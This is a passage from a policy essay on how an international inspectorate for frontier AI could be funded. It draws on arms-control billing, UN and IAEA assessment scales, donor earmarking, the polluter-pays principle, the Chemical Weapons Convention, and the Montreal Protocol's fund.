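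The US State Department's *Annex 14 Settlement of Accounts* (2002) sets out the billing system, which kept payments to a minimum. The parties exchanged itemised lists of what they had provided every three months and settled their accounts twice a year. If both had provided comparable goods and services in a category, neither side paid. Otherwise, the side with the lower costs paid the difference. To avoid arguments over invoices, they agreed on flat rates of $15,000 for a flight that took monitors to their post and $36,000 for a cargo flight. Bills were due within 30 days, and undisputed bills began to accrue interest if they were still unpaid after 180 days.

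Reciprocity did not require equal numbers of inspections. According to International Information Programs, the United States carried out 851 inspections in the 13 years of the INF regime, and the Soviet Union and its successors carried out 540. The Soviet side had declared 133 facilities and the American side 31. When the host pays for short visits, the country with more facilities to inspect usually pays more for hosting, while the other pays more for inspectors and flights.

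This model largely avoids free riding because each government pays for information it wants for itself. Under both treaties, inspectors needed their own government's permission to disclose what they had learned, so other countries had no right to the findings. No third government could cut the inspectors' budget. But other countries had to trust the superpowers' word on whether the treaties were working, even though their own safety depended on those treaties.

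Letting each state inspect every other would be a poor fit for the agreement among twenty states. It would create 380 separate inspecting relationships, and the operator of a large data centre might receive nineteen national teams in turn. A poor state with no AI experts would have a right it could not afford to use. Something similar happened on a small scale after the Soviet Union broke up. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine could all inspect American sites under START, but Russian inspectors made most of the visits. Russia may have had more to gain, like Big Atlantis, though it also inherited most of the weapons and probably most of the expertise.

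For an agreement between the United States and China alone, the START rules would be a good starting point. They would need one large addition, compensation for hosts, because the hosts would often be private companies and the largest cost might be idle chips. START required inspectors to avoid delaying a facility's work, which may be impossible for AI inspectors who need to disconnect part of a data centre. The INF rules set a modest precedent for compensation, since the visiting side paid if the two sides agreed to demolish or rebuild a structure to make room for monitoring equipment.

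### Assessed contributions and the governments that do not pay them

Within a country, governments usually address free riding through taxation. John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that nobody would build lighthouses out of self-interest unless the state repaid them from a compulsory levy, because passing ships could not be made to pay a toll. International organisations come closest to this with assessed contributions, which their members are legally bound to pay. The members agree on a budget, and a scale of assessments sets the percentage each one pays. The UN bases its scale mainly on national income.

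In the three-state example, C could no longer join without paying. A would also have more reason to support a larger budget, because every additional dollar from A would bring in money from B and C. Olson and Zeckhauser recommended this kind of cost-sharing, which doesn't require members to reveal what verification is worth to them. But a state's percentage of the cost may be very different from its share of the benefits, and a state that thinks it pays too much for what it gets will try to keep the budget small.

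International organisations can't force governments to pay their contributions. They can only withdraw some privilege of membership from those that don't. Curl cites the UN, which suspended Lebanon's voting rights in 2023, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which stops technical assistance to members that don't pay. He suggests that an AI organisation could suspend access to its reports, model evaluations, computing resources or emergency help.

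Some of these penalties would defeat an inspectorate's purpose. It cannot stop inspecting a state that is in arrears, because a state with something to hide could then avoid inspection by not paying. Withholding emergency help during an AI accident could endanger the debtor's neighbours. Taking away the state's vote or contracts for its firms would do less damage to the agreement, but a determined government might accept either loss.

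The penalty should also depend on why a government has not paid. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece would have had to defund its own research institutes to keep up its payments to CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN temporarily suspended the fees and kept Greece as a member. Curl concludes that an AI organisation needs enough money in hand to be flexible with members that cannot pay, and penalties for those that choose not to.

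Refusal by a powerful state is much harder to deal with. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for a UN peacekeeping operation in the Congo that they opposed. The Soviet Union eventually owed enough to lose its vote in the General Assembly under the UN Charter. The other members wanted to avoid a confrontation, so the Assembly held almost all of its 1964 session without formal votes.

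Olson and Zeckhauser found that UN members with smaller economies tended to pay less of what they owed. Across 97 members in 1961, the rank correlation between national income and the share of the normal assessment paid was 0.40. But arrears among small members do less harm. If ten members that each owe 0.1 per cent of a $100 million budget fail to pay, the agency loses $1 million, whereas one member with a 25 per cent share could withhold $25 million. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that large members would rarely threaten to withhold payment, because they value the common good most and lose most when it disappears. That is less reassuring for AI, because the largest contributors would probably also have the most to inspect, and a government that has just received an unwelcome finding may no longer value the inspectorate.

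### Gifts with conditions

When assessed contributions fall short, organisations ask for voluntary ones. According to Curl's article of October 2024, voluntary contributions provided over 75 per cent of the World Health Organization (WHO) budget and 95 per cent of the International Organization for Migration's. The WHO figure predates the American government's notice in January 2025 that it would leave, which showed that even a major contributor can withdraw entirely.

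Governments give so much voluntarily, despite the temptation to free ride, partly because they can earmark a gift for a purpose of their choice and so buy something close to a private good. Olson and Zeckhauser noticed the same thing in foreign aid, where donors often concentrated on their present or former colonies. Earmarking brings in money that governments would otherwise keep, but it lets donors shape the work without winning a vote on the budget. Curl adds that staff must spend time raising money and reporting to donors.

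An organisation that depends on its donors may also become afraid to offend them. Curl reports that some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an international emergency because it feared losing Chinese contributions. This is hard to establish, since the WHO also needed China's cooperation to get information about the outbreak and would have had reason to be careful however it was funded. The risk is clearer for an AI inspectorate, because the United States and China would both be obvious donors, and a finding against either would help the other.

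Nuclear inspection offers a more favourable example. The 2015 agreement between Iran and six other powers gave the IAEA much more monitoring to do, at an estimated cost of about €9.2 million a year. The agency first paid for the work with voluntary, extra-budgetary contributions, and later moved part of the cost into its regular budget. The contributions let inspectors start without waiting for a new agreement on everyone's dues. But important work then depended on donors who could have stopped giving, and several of the likely donors were Iran's opponents in the dispute.

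Curl endorses three safeguards that the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas proposed for earmarked gifts. A project should have a minimum number of donors, no donor should provide more than a fixed percentage of a programme's budget, and the organisation should define in advance which conditions it accepts. It might, for example, let a donor reserve money for vaccines but not for vaccines made in the donor's own country.

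To keep donors from choosing whom it inspects, an AI verification agency could accept money for power meters at all large data centres but refuse money for inspecting a particular rival of the donor. The rule would need an exception for cases like Iran's, where gifts paid for monitoring a single country, but that country had agreed to the monitoring and the terms of the agreement determined the inspectors' tasks.

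### Could the inspectors carry on without the gifts?

Curl proposes a stricter test, that the organisation as a whole should be able to perform its core functions without any voluntary contributions. By his figures, the WHO would keep less than a quarter of its budget and the migration agency 5 per cent, so both would almost certainly fail. The IAEA does much better, with a regular budget that covers about 77 per cent of the cost of its full plans for nuclear verification in 2026.

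Whether the IAEA passes the test depends on what is in the other 23 per cent. An agency could appear to pass by calling any work without secure funding peripheral, so the treaty itself should list the core functions. For the twenty states, the list would probably include routine inspections, analysis of monitoring data, and enough spare staff for an urgent visit. Training courses and one-off reports could depend on gifts, as Curl allows.

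The test also does not account for members withholding their assessed contributions. Suppose an AI inspectorate's core work costs $70 million a year, and it receives $80 million in assessed contributions and $20 million in gifts. It could lose all the gifts and still have $10 million to spare. If a member with a 25 per cent share then withheld its $20 million, the inspectorate would have only $60 million and would have to cut core work. A reserve of $10 million would cover the gap for one year. Alternatively, the treaty could cap each member's share at 10 per cent, so that a refusal by one member would cost at most $8 million and leave enough for core work. The cap would protect the inspectorate from any single government, but smaller members would have to pay more.

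Earning its own income would also help the agency. Curl notes that the ITU raised 20.9 per cent of its 2024 budget from sources such as publication sales and filing fees, and he suggests that an AI organisation could charge for audits. He estimates that such fees would bring in $10 million a year, which would just fill the gap in this example if companies had to pay and governments could not divert the money.

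The strongest argument against Curl's test is that it could leave the agency with less money and make it slower to respond. Banning gifts for core work would not by itself persuade governments to pay more. AI also changes faster than budgets do, so if a new kind of chip made the existing monitors useless, an agency that had to wait for higher assessments might be unable to monitor compliance for a year or more. A sensible compromise would let gifts from several donors pay for urgent core work for a fixed period, perhaps two years. Members would be bound in advance to take over the cost through their assessed contributions.

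## The polluter-pays principle: charging those who create the risk

An inspectorate funded by governments can lose that funding, so the twenty states might prefer to charge the companies whose models they want to check. Environmental policy has had such a rule, the polluter-pays principle, for half a century. The principle covers fewer costs than its name suggests, and how well it fits AI depends partly on which costs those are.

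### What polluters pay for

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, produced the first international version of the polluter-pays principle in its *Recommendation of the Council on Guiding Principles concerning International Economic Aspects* (1972). Its members agreed that the polluter "should bear the expenses" of the measures authorities require to keep the environment "in an acceptable state", and that the prices of polluting goods should reflect those expenses. They were also concerned about trade, because factories whose government paid for their filters could undercut foreign rivals that had bought their own.

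The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Implementation of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1974) calls the rule a "fundamental principle" for allocating the costs of preventing and controlling pollution. It says that governments should not, as a general rule, help polluters with those costs. Any help must go only to parts of the economy that would otherwise face severe difficulties, last for a limited period fixed in advance, and avoid significant distortions of trade. The Recommendation is less strict about aid for experiments with new pollution controls. By the same reasoning, governments could pay for research into monitoring devices for AI and still charge developers for the devices' use.

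Principle 16 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, is broader but less firm. National authorities "should endeavour" to include environmental costs in prices, on the understanding that "the polluter should, in principle, bear the cost of pollution". They should also consider the public interest and avoid distorting trade.

Suppose solvent from a factory gets into a river. Somebody has to pay for a filter, for the fish that died, and for the official who samples the water. Under the OECD texts of 1972 and 1974, the factory pays for the filter. The Rio wording is broad enough to cover the fish too. Neither mentions the official, whose job is equivalent to an AI inspector's.

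The OECD's *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002) reviews how the principle developed and finds that "certain formulations" also make polluters pay the authorities' costs of measurement, surveillance and inspection, because terms such as "pollution control" are broad enough to include them. The principle therefore supports charging AI developers for verification, but only on a generous reading of the texts.

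National laws also differ on whether polluters must pay for damage. A 1995 French law covers only the costs of preventing, reducing and controlling pollution, while a 1999 Belgian law on the marine environment adds the cost of repairing damage. Under the narrow reading of the principle, a factory that meets official standards owes nothing for the pollution those standards allow. An AI treaty would need to settle whether accident victims could still sue a developer that had paid for its inspections.

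The principle also has a weak legal basis between countries. The 1972 text expressly excludes pollution that crosses borders, and an AI model that endangers other countries is a cross-border risk. According to the OECD paper, one could extend the rule to such cases, since polluters should face the same treatment wherever the damage falls, but opinions differ on whether it is a general rule of international law. States that wanted to apply it to AI would have to write it into their agreement.

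### From factories to AI developers

The argument for charging AI developers has three premises:

1. Developing frontier AI imposes a risk on people outside the company.
2. That risk creates the need for verification.
3. Whoever creates the need for a safeguard should pay for it.

If all three are true, frontier developers should pay for verification. Each is partly true.

Many developers have partly conceded that their models could endanger outsiders. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not bring below a set threshold, which implies that a model could exceed it. The principle has never required damage to have occurred, so it can apply even though critics may object that experts dispute the risk and that nobody has suffered the catastrophe in question. A factory has to install its filter before its pollution harms anyone, and the OECD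 paper refers to pollution that polluters cause "or risk causing".

The dispute over the size of the risk is harder to settle. Officials can measure how poisonous a solvent is, but nobody can yet measure how dangerous an unbuilt model will be. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper on possible institutions for governing AI, Belfield (2024) concedes that there is no scientific consensus on the risks of coming models, and argues that testing would supply the missing evidence. Drug companies pay for trials even when the drugs turn out to be safe, and it seems reasonable to treat AI developers the same way. This justifies charging them for tests and inspections, but not for the expected damage from a catastrophe, which no one can estimate with any confidence.

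The need for verification comes from distrust between states as well as from risk. If the twenty states all believed each other's reports, a dangerous training run would still need safety measures, but nobody would have to visit the data centre. Two identical data centres could need very different amounts of checking if other states trusted only one of the host countries. Rivalry between governments therefore causes part of the cost, and an honest developer could fairly ask why it should pay for that part.

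Developers cause some of the distrust by keeping their work secret. They have good commercial reasons to do so, and publishing a dangerous model would create risks. But some of the most expensive equipment, such as the mutually verified data centre, is needed largely because inspectors must check a company's claims without exposing its secrets. The company benefits directly from that protection and should probably pay for it. A government that demands more inspections than the risk warrants, perhaps to harass a rival, should likewise pay for the extra ones.

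The polluter-pays principle is better stated as the claim that those who impose a risk on others for their own gain should pay to control it than as the claim that whoever creates a need should pay for it. The broader claim would make a journalist pay for police protection if her article drew a death threat, which few people would accept. Companies that expect to profit from frontier models fit the narrower version well. A university that trained a large model for public research would fit it less well, although it might put others in just as much danger.

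The OECD defended its rule mainly on efficiency grounds. If a product's price leaves out the damage it does, people buy too much of it, and producers who have to pay for their pollution have a reason to pollute less. This argument is weaker for AI verification because even the top of Curl's range is tiny beside the industry's spending, and a company would be unlikely to redesign a model to avoid its share of the cost. The case for charging developers therefore depends mostly on fairness, unless the charge rises steeply with the risk.

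### Benefits, reluctant states and higher prices

Developers create benefits as well as risks. The same model might help chemists find new drugs and help a criminal make a poison. Power stations also create both, and their customers pay for the electricity, while the people who breathe the smoke aren't compensated. AI users similarly pay developers for the benefits through subscriptions.

The objection is stronger when benefits reach people who do not pay, for example when a developer gives a scientific tool away. The OECD paper accepts that governments sometimes need to use subsidies to encourage such activities. A government could subsidise the tool and still charge the developer for inspections. If it instead subtracted the benefits from the charge, a developer whose model was both very useful and very dangerous might pay nothing, and would then have no financial reason to make it safer.

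A charge could also deter states from joining the agreement. Frontier development is concentrated in a few countries, so their companies would pay almost the whole bill, and a state outside the agreement could attract developers by offering them neither inspections nor charges. The best reply is to make membership worth more than the charge. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states whose rules for frontier AI had international certification could import the most advanced chips. A developer that moved to a state outside the agreement to avoid a few million dollars in charges would then lose access to the hardware it needed. But the states an agreement would need most are those that could make such chips themselves, and the threat would have little effect on them.

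Members could also charge developers based outside the agreement that sell AI services to customers inside it. The United States once taxed certain chemicals, including imported ones, to pay for cleaning up polluted sites. The European Economic Community objected that the imports had caused no pollution on American soil. According to the OECD paper, a trade panel held in 1987 that the rules allowed but did not require a government to follow the polluter-pays principle in such a case. A government that taxed foreign AI would have a stronger argument, since a model can do harm wherever people use it. But many AI products are services, which have their own trade rules.

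Companies would pass much of the charge on to their customers, which is a fair objection if the aim is to punish shareholders. The OECD's members, however, wanted prices to include the cost of pollution control, so that the people who used polluting products would pay for it. If developers passed on an annual charge of $500 million in full to 500 million customers, each would pay an average of $1 a year. Taxpayers who never used AI would pay nothing, which they might prefer to funding an inspectorate through their taxes.

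### When owners of chemical weapons pay for inspectors

The closest precedent in arms control is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and requires its members to destroy any chemical weapons they have. Under *Article IV* (OPCW text), each state "shall meet the costs" of destroying its weapons and of verifying their storage and destruction. *Article V* (FAS copy) applies the same rule to the plants that made the weapons. Unlike the OECD recommendations and the Rio Declaration, the convention clearly charges states for the inspectors.

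The rule has two exceptions. First, the OPCW's Executive Council, a group of elected member states, can decide that a possessor need not pay for verification. Second, if possessors agree to inspect each other, the Council can limit the OPCW's inspectors to supplementary checks. All members share the cost of those checks according to the UN scale of assessments. An AI treaty could include an exception like the second to encourage the United States and China to inspect each other.

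The OPCW pays for these inspections first and then invoices the possessor, which has 90 days to pay. This caused trouble early on. The organisation's budget for 2000 relied on 17.9 million Dutch guilders (about €8.1 million) in reimbursements (OPCW, 2001). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the budgets had overestimated this income and that possessors owed more than $2 million in June 2002. These were among several budgeting problems that contributed to a $2.8 million deficit in 2000 and to cuts in the number of inspections in 2001.

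The United States, the organisation's largest contributor, was also the largest debtor. It owed more than $1.4 million of the $2 million, according to GAO findings reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. By comparison, the Acronym Institute reported that the 31 states two or more years behind with their ordinary contributions in April 2001 owed about €660,000 between them, and those states had lost their votes. Charging those who create the risk makes the inspectorate depend on a few payers, who may be powerful enough to pay late without much fear of the consequences.

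The OPCW's *Cash Situation and the Use of the Working Capital Fund* (2020) reported that €6.6 million in reimbursements for inspections was outstanding at the end of August 2020, including €3.7 million unpaid since 2014. The total was about four-fifths of the organisation's €8.1 million reserve for cash shortages. An AI inspectorate could avoid much of the risk of such arrears by collecting a deposit before each year's inspections and settling the difference afterwards.

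The charge also varies a lot from year to year. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021) reports what the United States paid.

| US fiscal year | Ordinary contribution | Charge for inspecting weapons and weapons plants |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | €14.4 million | €3.5 million |
| 2019 | €14.8 million | €0.35 million |
| 2020 | €14.8 million | €0.97 million |

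The inspection charge fell by nine-tenths in a single year, while the ordinary contribution barely changed. Over the three years, the inspection charge came to about 11 per cent of the ordinary contribution, so the possessor-pays rule accounted for a fairly small part of the total bill even for a country with a chemical arsenal.

The inspection charges probably didn't speed up the destruction either. The convention originally allowed ten years, with a possible extension to April 2012, according to the Italian research institute IAI. The United States, the last member with declared weapons, finished only in 2023 (OPCW, 2024). A longer programme meant more years of charges, but they were small and gave little reason to rush the dangerous work of dismantling old shells.

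Other countries also paid some of the costs that the convention assigns to possessors. Russia declared the largest stockpile, and the United States, Germany and other governments helped pay for its destruction plants. This departs from the polluter-pays principle, because potential victims of the weapons paid part of the possessor's costs. It was probably still worth the money to them, since a large stock of nerve agent might otherwise have remained in place for much longer. The OECD paper acknowledges that in some conditions the most efficient solution is for the victim to pay the polluter. Similarly, a government that feared a foreign AI model might rather help pay for its inspection than leave it unchecked.

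Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states that possess banned weapons, or the plants that made them, pay for the inspections of both. Ordinary chemical plants also need inspecting, because some could make weapons, but all member states share that cost through their contributions. A data centre that trains permitted models is more like an ordinary chemical plant. The convention is therefore a good precedent for charging a developer that has to dismantle a forbidden model, but it supports developers who object to paying for routine inspections of lawful work, the charge they would most want to contest. A defender of that charge could reply that chemical companies earn most of their income from products that nobody would inspect for arms-control reasons, whereas frontier models are the main business of some AI companies and the source of the risk.

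### Compute, spending or revenue

If developers are to pay, the treaty needs a formula for each company's share. The formula could be based on the computation used to train a company's models, its spending on AI, or its revenue from AI. Suppose three companies must share a $100 million inspection bill. A research lab trains very large models but has few customers. A software company trains smaller models and sells them to many people. A start-up has unusually efficient methods, so it needs less computation than the lab to train a model that may be just as dangerous.

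| | Research lab | Software company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation in the year (operations) | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| AI spending | $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| AI revenue | $5 billion | $40 billion | $5 billion |
| Charge based on computation | $60 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Charge based on spending | $40 million | $40 million | $20 million |
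| Charge based on revenue | $10 million | $80 million | $10 million |

Computation tracks the risk best in this example, though a charge based on it would be too low for the start-up. Belfield explains that regulators would rather go by what a model can do, but they often learn that only after training, so they use computation, which a developer can estimate in advance. The link between computation and risk depends on larger training runs continuing to produce more capable models. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken his proposals, and either would also weaken the charge.

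Inspectors who check a limit on training already have to measure computation, so the charge would need little extra equipment. But it would give companies a financial reason to understate their figures, on top of any reason they had to hide a forbidden run. A flat fee above a threshold would also encourage them to stop just short of it. If every run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations incurred a $10 million fee, a company planning a run 1 per cent over the threshold could avoid the whole fee by cutting that 1 per cent. A charge of $10 million for each 10<sup>26</sup> operations above the threshold would avoid this, because the company would owe only $100,000 for the same run.

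The greater difficulty with charging for training runs is that they are irregular. Belfield, writing in 2024, expected only a few companies to carry out frontier training runs, each only once or twice a year. In a year without a large run, the agency would collect no money but would still have to pay inspectors to confirm that nobody had carried one out in secret. A charge on the number of advanced chips a company controls would bring in steadier income, and inspectors would probably count the chips anyway. Companies that use their chips only to run finished models would also have to pay, but inspectors have to check those chips too.

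Spending is easier to find in company accounts, and it gives some idea of how much development is happening. A charge of 0.05 per cent, the rate in one proposal for an industry contribution, would raise about $360 million from the $725 billion that the four largest investors planned to spend in 2026. But accountants would have to decide which data centres count as AI, and a company could move costs into its general cloud business. The same computing capacity could also be counted twice, once when one company builds a data centre and again when another rents it. A charge on all AI spending would also fall on safety research. Exempting that research would be sensible, but it would give companies a reason to label ordinary engineering as safety work.

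Of the three measures, revenue tracks risk the worst. A developer that gave away a dangerous model, or a military laboratory that sold nothing, would pay nothing. Revenue works reasonably well for a company that sells only AI subscriptions, but less well for one that uses AI to improve its search results or advertising, because it is hard to say how much of that income comes from AI. A multinational could also avoid the charge by recording sales in a subsidiary outside the agreement. A revenue charge makes more sense as a contribution from those who gain most from AI, or who can most easily afford it, than as a charge for creating risk.

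Alternatively, the agency could bill each company for the cost of its inspections, as the OPCW bills possessors. Charges would then track the need for verification most closely. But a company's bill would depend on how often inspectors decided to visit, and both sides could argue over invoices instead of evidence. A mixed formula looks better. A yearly charge based on chips would pay for the standing inspectorate, and a company that made an inspection harder than necessary would pay the extra cost.

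Existing proposals use some of these ideas but don't quite apply the principle. Companies would pay Curl's audit fee directly, but its purpose is to give an international organisation some income of its own. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who headed France's AI summit, called for a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism, but the money was meant for computing infrastructure in developing countries. Regulators in other industries charge the companies they supervise, which is a closer model for AI.

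### Billing the state or the company

The polluter is usually the party that controls the polluting activity, according to the OECD paper. For a training run, that is normally the developer. But a treaty binds states, and an international agency may have no power to make a company pay. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by charging states, which was simple because they owned most of the weapons. For AI, the agency could bill the state, which could then recover the money from the developer under its own law.

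If a government paid for verification and never recovered the money, it would be subsidising the developer. The OECD's 1974 rule was meant to discourage such subsidies, because companies in other countries would still be paying their own costs. The treaty could require members to recover the cost, with a temporary exception for countries building their first large data centres. A government that ran its own AI laboratory would pay as the developer.

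Sometimes it would be unclear which state to bill. An American company might train a model in a rented data centre in another country, and each government could claim that the other should pay. The simplest solution would be to bill the state where the data centre is located for inspecting the site, and the state where the developer has its headquarters for any examination of the company's records. Each government would then pay for the work it was best placed to help inspectors do.

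The charge need not be collected directly from the polluter either. The European Commission has long accepted that a government may place it wherever it is easiest to administer and does most to improve the environment. Belfield points out that many steps in the supply chain for AI chips involve only one to three companies. A small surcharge on each advanced chip could therefore reach developers through their suppliers, much as a fuel tax reaches drivers through pump prices. Smuggled chips would escape the surcharge, and careful and reckless buyers would pay the same amount. But the agency would have its money before the chip was switched on, and would not have to pursue governments for unpaid bills years later.

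## Ability to pay and benefit received

A charge on AI developers would cost most governments nothing, because frontier developers are based in only a few countries. An agreement could spread the cost more widely by charging governments according to their ability to pay or how much they benefit. The UN divides its budget mainly by income, while the International Maritime Organization uses the size of a member's merchant fleet and the World Trade Organization uses its share of trade.

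### From national income to a UN bill

The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) reaffirms that members should pay "broadly according to capacity to pay", and lists the elements of the formula for 2025 to 2027. Suppose an AI inspectorate with a $100 million budget adopted that formula, and one member was a poor state with 80 million people. The state's income averages $84 billion a year, out of $101 trillion for all members. This example uses the real percentages from the rules but invented figures for incomes and debts.

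| Step | Effect on the poor state | Its share | Its bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average national income | Counts $84 billion out of $101 trillion | 0.083% | $83,200 |
| Debt adjustment | Counts $80 billion out of $100 trillion | 0.080% | $80,000 |
| Discount for low income per head | Removes 73.6% of the share | 0.021% | $21,100 |
| Floor of 0.001% | None, because its share is higher | 0.021% | $21,100 |
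| Cap of 0.01% for least developed countries | Cuts the share by about half | 0.010% | $10,000 |
| Ceiling of 22% | None | 0.010% | $10,000 |

A scale that starts from national income assumes that each dollar of income adds equally to a country's ability to pay, wherever it is earned. This starting point ignores a country's accumulated wealth, the gap between its rich and poor citizens, and how much the country gains from the organisation. The UN averages income over periods of three and six years, which makes bills more stable but less current. A country in a sudden slump still pays a share based partly on its earlier, higher income, and an AI boom would take several years to raise a country's share in full.

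The UN also has to convert incomes into dollars. Its Committee on Contributions used market exchange rates for every country except Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela, according to a UN report. Market rates show how many dollars a government could buy, which matters when the bill is in dollars, but they understate living standards in poor countries.

For the debt adjustment, the UN subtracts an eighth of a country's external debt from its annual income, because it assumes borrowers repay over eight years. High-income countries don't qualify. The state in the example owes $32 billion, so it can deduct $4 billion. The adjustment gives repaying creditors priority over paying the UN, and it treats a loan that built a profitable port the same as one that a government wasted.

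The discount for low income does most of the work. It applies to countries whose income per head is below the average for all members, and it grows with the gap:

discount = 80% × (average income per head − the country's income per head) ÷ average income per head

If the average is $12,500 and the state's income is $1,000 per head, the gap is 92 per cent and the discount is 73.6 per cent. Countries above the average pay the amount the discount removes. The discount rests on the judgement that a dollar is a greater sacrifice for a poor population than for a rich one. The Committee on Contributions called it "an essential element" of the scale but noted other ways to set the threshold. That choice matters most to middle-income countries. Lowering the threshold from $12,500 to $10,000 would reduce the poor state's discount only from 73.6 to 72 per cent, but would reduce the discount for a country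 with $8,000 per head from 28.8 to 16 per cent.

The last three steps override the calculation. The floor is based on the view that every member should pay something, and 28 members now pay the minimum. When the floor was higher, supporters of lowering it told a UN budget committee that some of the poorest members could not even maintain a permanent mission in New York, according to a United Nations record. The cap for least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest and most vulnerable economies, is based on the belief that a very poor country shouldn't owe much more just because it has many people. Bangladesh therefore pays the same percentage as Nepal, although its economy is about ten times larger.

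The ceiling lets the richest member pay less than its income would imply. Only the United States reaches it, and the other members cover the difference. A ceiling also makes the organisation less dependent on one government, but no economic principle sets it at 22 per cent. The constitution of UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, allows up to 25 per cent. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) also starts from 25 per cent for the largest payer, and multiplies most other members' UN shares by about 0.962 so that the total remains 100 per cent.

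The twenty states in the running example would instead have to raise their shares. If together they paid 80 per cent of the UN budget, each share would rise by a quarter before the new agency applied any limits of its own. They would probably also have to renegotiate the ceiling. Even an established formula lacks unanimous support, since the UN General Assembly adopted the current scale by 157 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions.

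### How the IAEA shielded poorer members

The IAEA added a second discount to the UN's, but only for the cost of nuclear inspections. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in March 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspections. That June the agency's board asked a committee to consider "at the earliest possible moment" how to pay for them, according to an IAEA report. South Vietnam's delegate called the financing the "most thorny issue" remaining and hoped for a compromise that most developing countries could accept, an IAEA record of the 1970 debate shows. These countries had a reasonable complaint, because the inspections mostly concerned the nuclear industries of richer states.

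The compromise appears in the IAEA's *Assessments of Members' Contributions towards the Agency's Administrative Expenses* (1971), which separated the cost of nuclear safeguards from the rest of the budget. A country qualified for relief if its income per head was less than a third of the average among the ten richest members. It then paid either half its normal share of safeguards costs or 16.9 per cent of its contribution to the rest of the budget, whichever was smaller, but never less than its 1971 rate applied to the 1971 safeguards budget. Members that did not qualify covered the shortfall. According to an IAEA account of the negotiations, this would in practice hold developing countries' safeguards payments at their 1971 level.

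The IAEA's *Assessment of Members' Contributions towards the Agency's Administrative Expenses* (1971), a note by its director general, records an understanding among members that nobody would invoke the arrangement as a precedent in the agency or any other international organisation. France still asked for its disapproval to be recorded, and Italy and South Africa had reservations, according to an IAEA committee report. A poor state negotiating an AI treaty therefore couldn't claim that the IAEA's members had accepted a general right to cheaper inspections, though it could point out that they had found such a discount necessary and kept it for decades.

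In 1990 and 1991 a working group looked for a more permanent formula. One draft, in an IAEA document, made all states responsible for contributing, with voluntary relief for those of limited means. But according to a later IAEA report, the group's general principles immediately produced "reservations and diverse interpretations". The discussion then moved to how safeguards finance was connected with technical assistance and the number of seats on the board. AI negotiators could expect similar bargaining. A government asked to fund inspections of other countries' data centres may want access to computing power or a seat on the governing body in return.

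The IAEA's *Revised Arrangements for the Assessment of Members' Contributions*, adopted in 1995, simplified the discount. Shielded members would pay half their normal rate and nothing towards any growth in the safeguards budget beyond inflation. The ten largest contributors could not qualify, however low their income per head. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million and shielded members' normal rates add up to 10 per cent. They would pay $5 million instead of $10 million, and everyone else's bill would rise by about 5.6 per cent. If the budget then grew by $10 million in real terms, the other members would pay all of it, which would give them a strong reason to resist the increase.

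Five years later the members decided to end shielding. The IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (2000) divided the shielded countries into four groups by income and gave the poorest the longest time to adjust. It also tied their payments to the actual safeguards budget. The IAEA's *Financing of Safeguards* (2003) then postponed the start of the process to 2006 for the richest group and 2008 for the others.

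| Group, by income per head in 2000 | Years to reach the normal rate | Year of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20% of the average among the 15 richest members | 7 | 2012 |
| 11% to 20% | 12 | 2019 |
| Below 11%, but not a least developed country | 17 | 2024 |
| Least developed countries | 25 | 2032, at the present pace |

In 2026 only the least developed countries still get a discount, and they pay 88 per cent of their normal rate for safeguards. For a country at the UN's cap of 0.01 per cent, the discount is worth about €2,000 a year. Shielding has become almost irrelevant because the UN scale already gives these countries a large discount. An AI agency that adopted the UN scale would have little need for a further discount, unless its members wanted to offer one temporarily to encourage countries to join. The IAEA's experience suggests agreeing on an end date at the start and reviewing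 which countries qualify. The IAEA froze its groups in 2000, so a country that grew rich quickly stayed on the slower timetable it had been given when it was poorer.

### Paying for poorer states to comply

A poor government with a low assessment may still lack the means to comply with an agreement. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, addresses this through its Multilateral Fund. Under Article 10, which the parties rewrote in 1990, richer members pay into the fund according to the UN scale. The fund covers the "agreed incremental costs" that developing countries incur in complying with the treaty's limits.

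An incremental cost is the extra expense of complying. Suppose a refrigerator factory would have spent $1 million on a new machine anyway, but one that works without the banned chemicals costs $1.4 million. The incremental cost is $400,000. If the new machine also saves $100,000 in running costs, the fund might pay $300,000. The cost must also be "agreed", which means that the fund's executive committee has to approve it, so a government can't bill the fund for whatever it spent on compliance. This protects donors from inflated claims.

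The fund has paid for reporting and some national monitoring since the early 1990s, although it is not obvious from the treaty that it should, because annual reporting is a separate duty from the limits themselves. It does so through what it calls institutional strengthening. Much of this money supports national ozone offices, which help to control imports, collect data and prepare reports. The fund does not pay for international inspectors, because the protocol has none.

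In 2018 atmospheric scientists found an increase in emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, that governments' reports did not account for. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Independent measurement was still needed even though national offices had been funded. Money for an AI fund would likewise have to come on top of the budget for inspections.

The equivalent of an ozone office would be a small national office that monitors AI hardware. Krawec suggests adapting the IAEA's inventory reports so that operators declare the chips, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems in each data centre. The office would collect those declarations, keep them confidential and send them to the international agency. It might also compare them with customs records to check for chips that had entered the country without appearing in any inventory.

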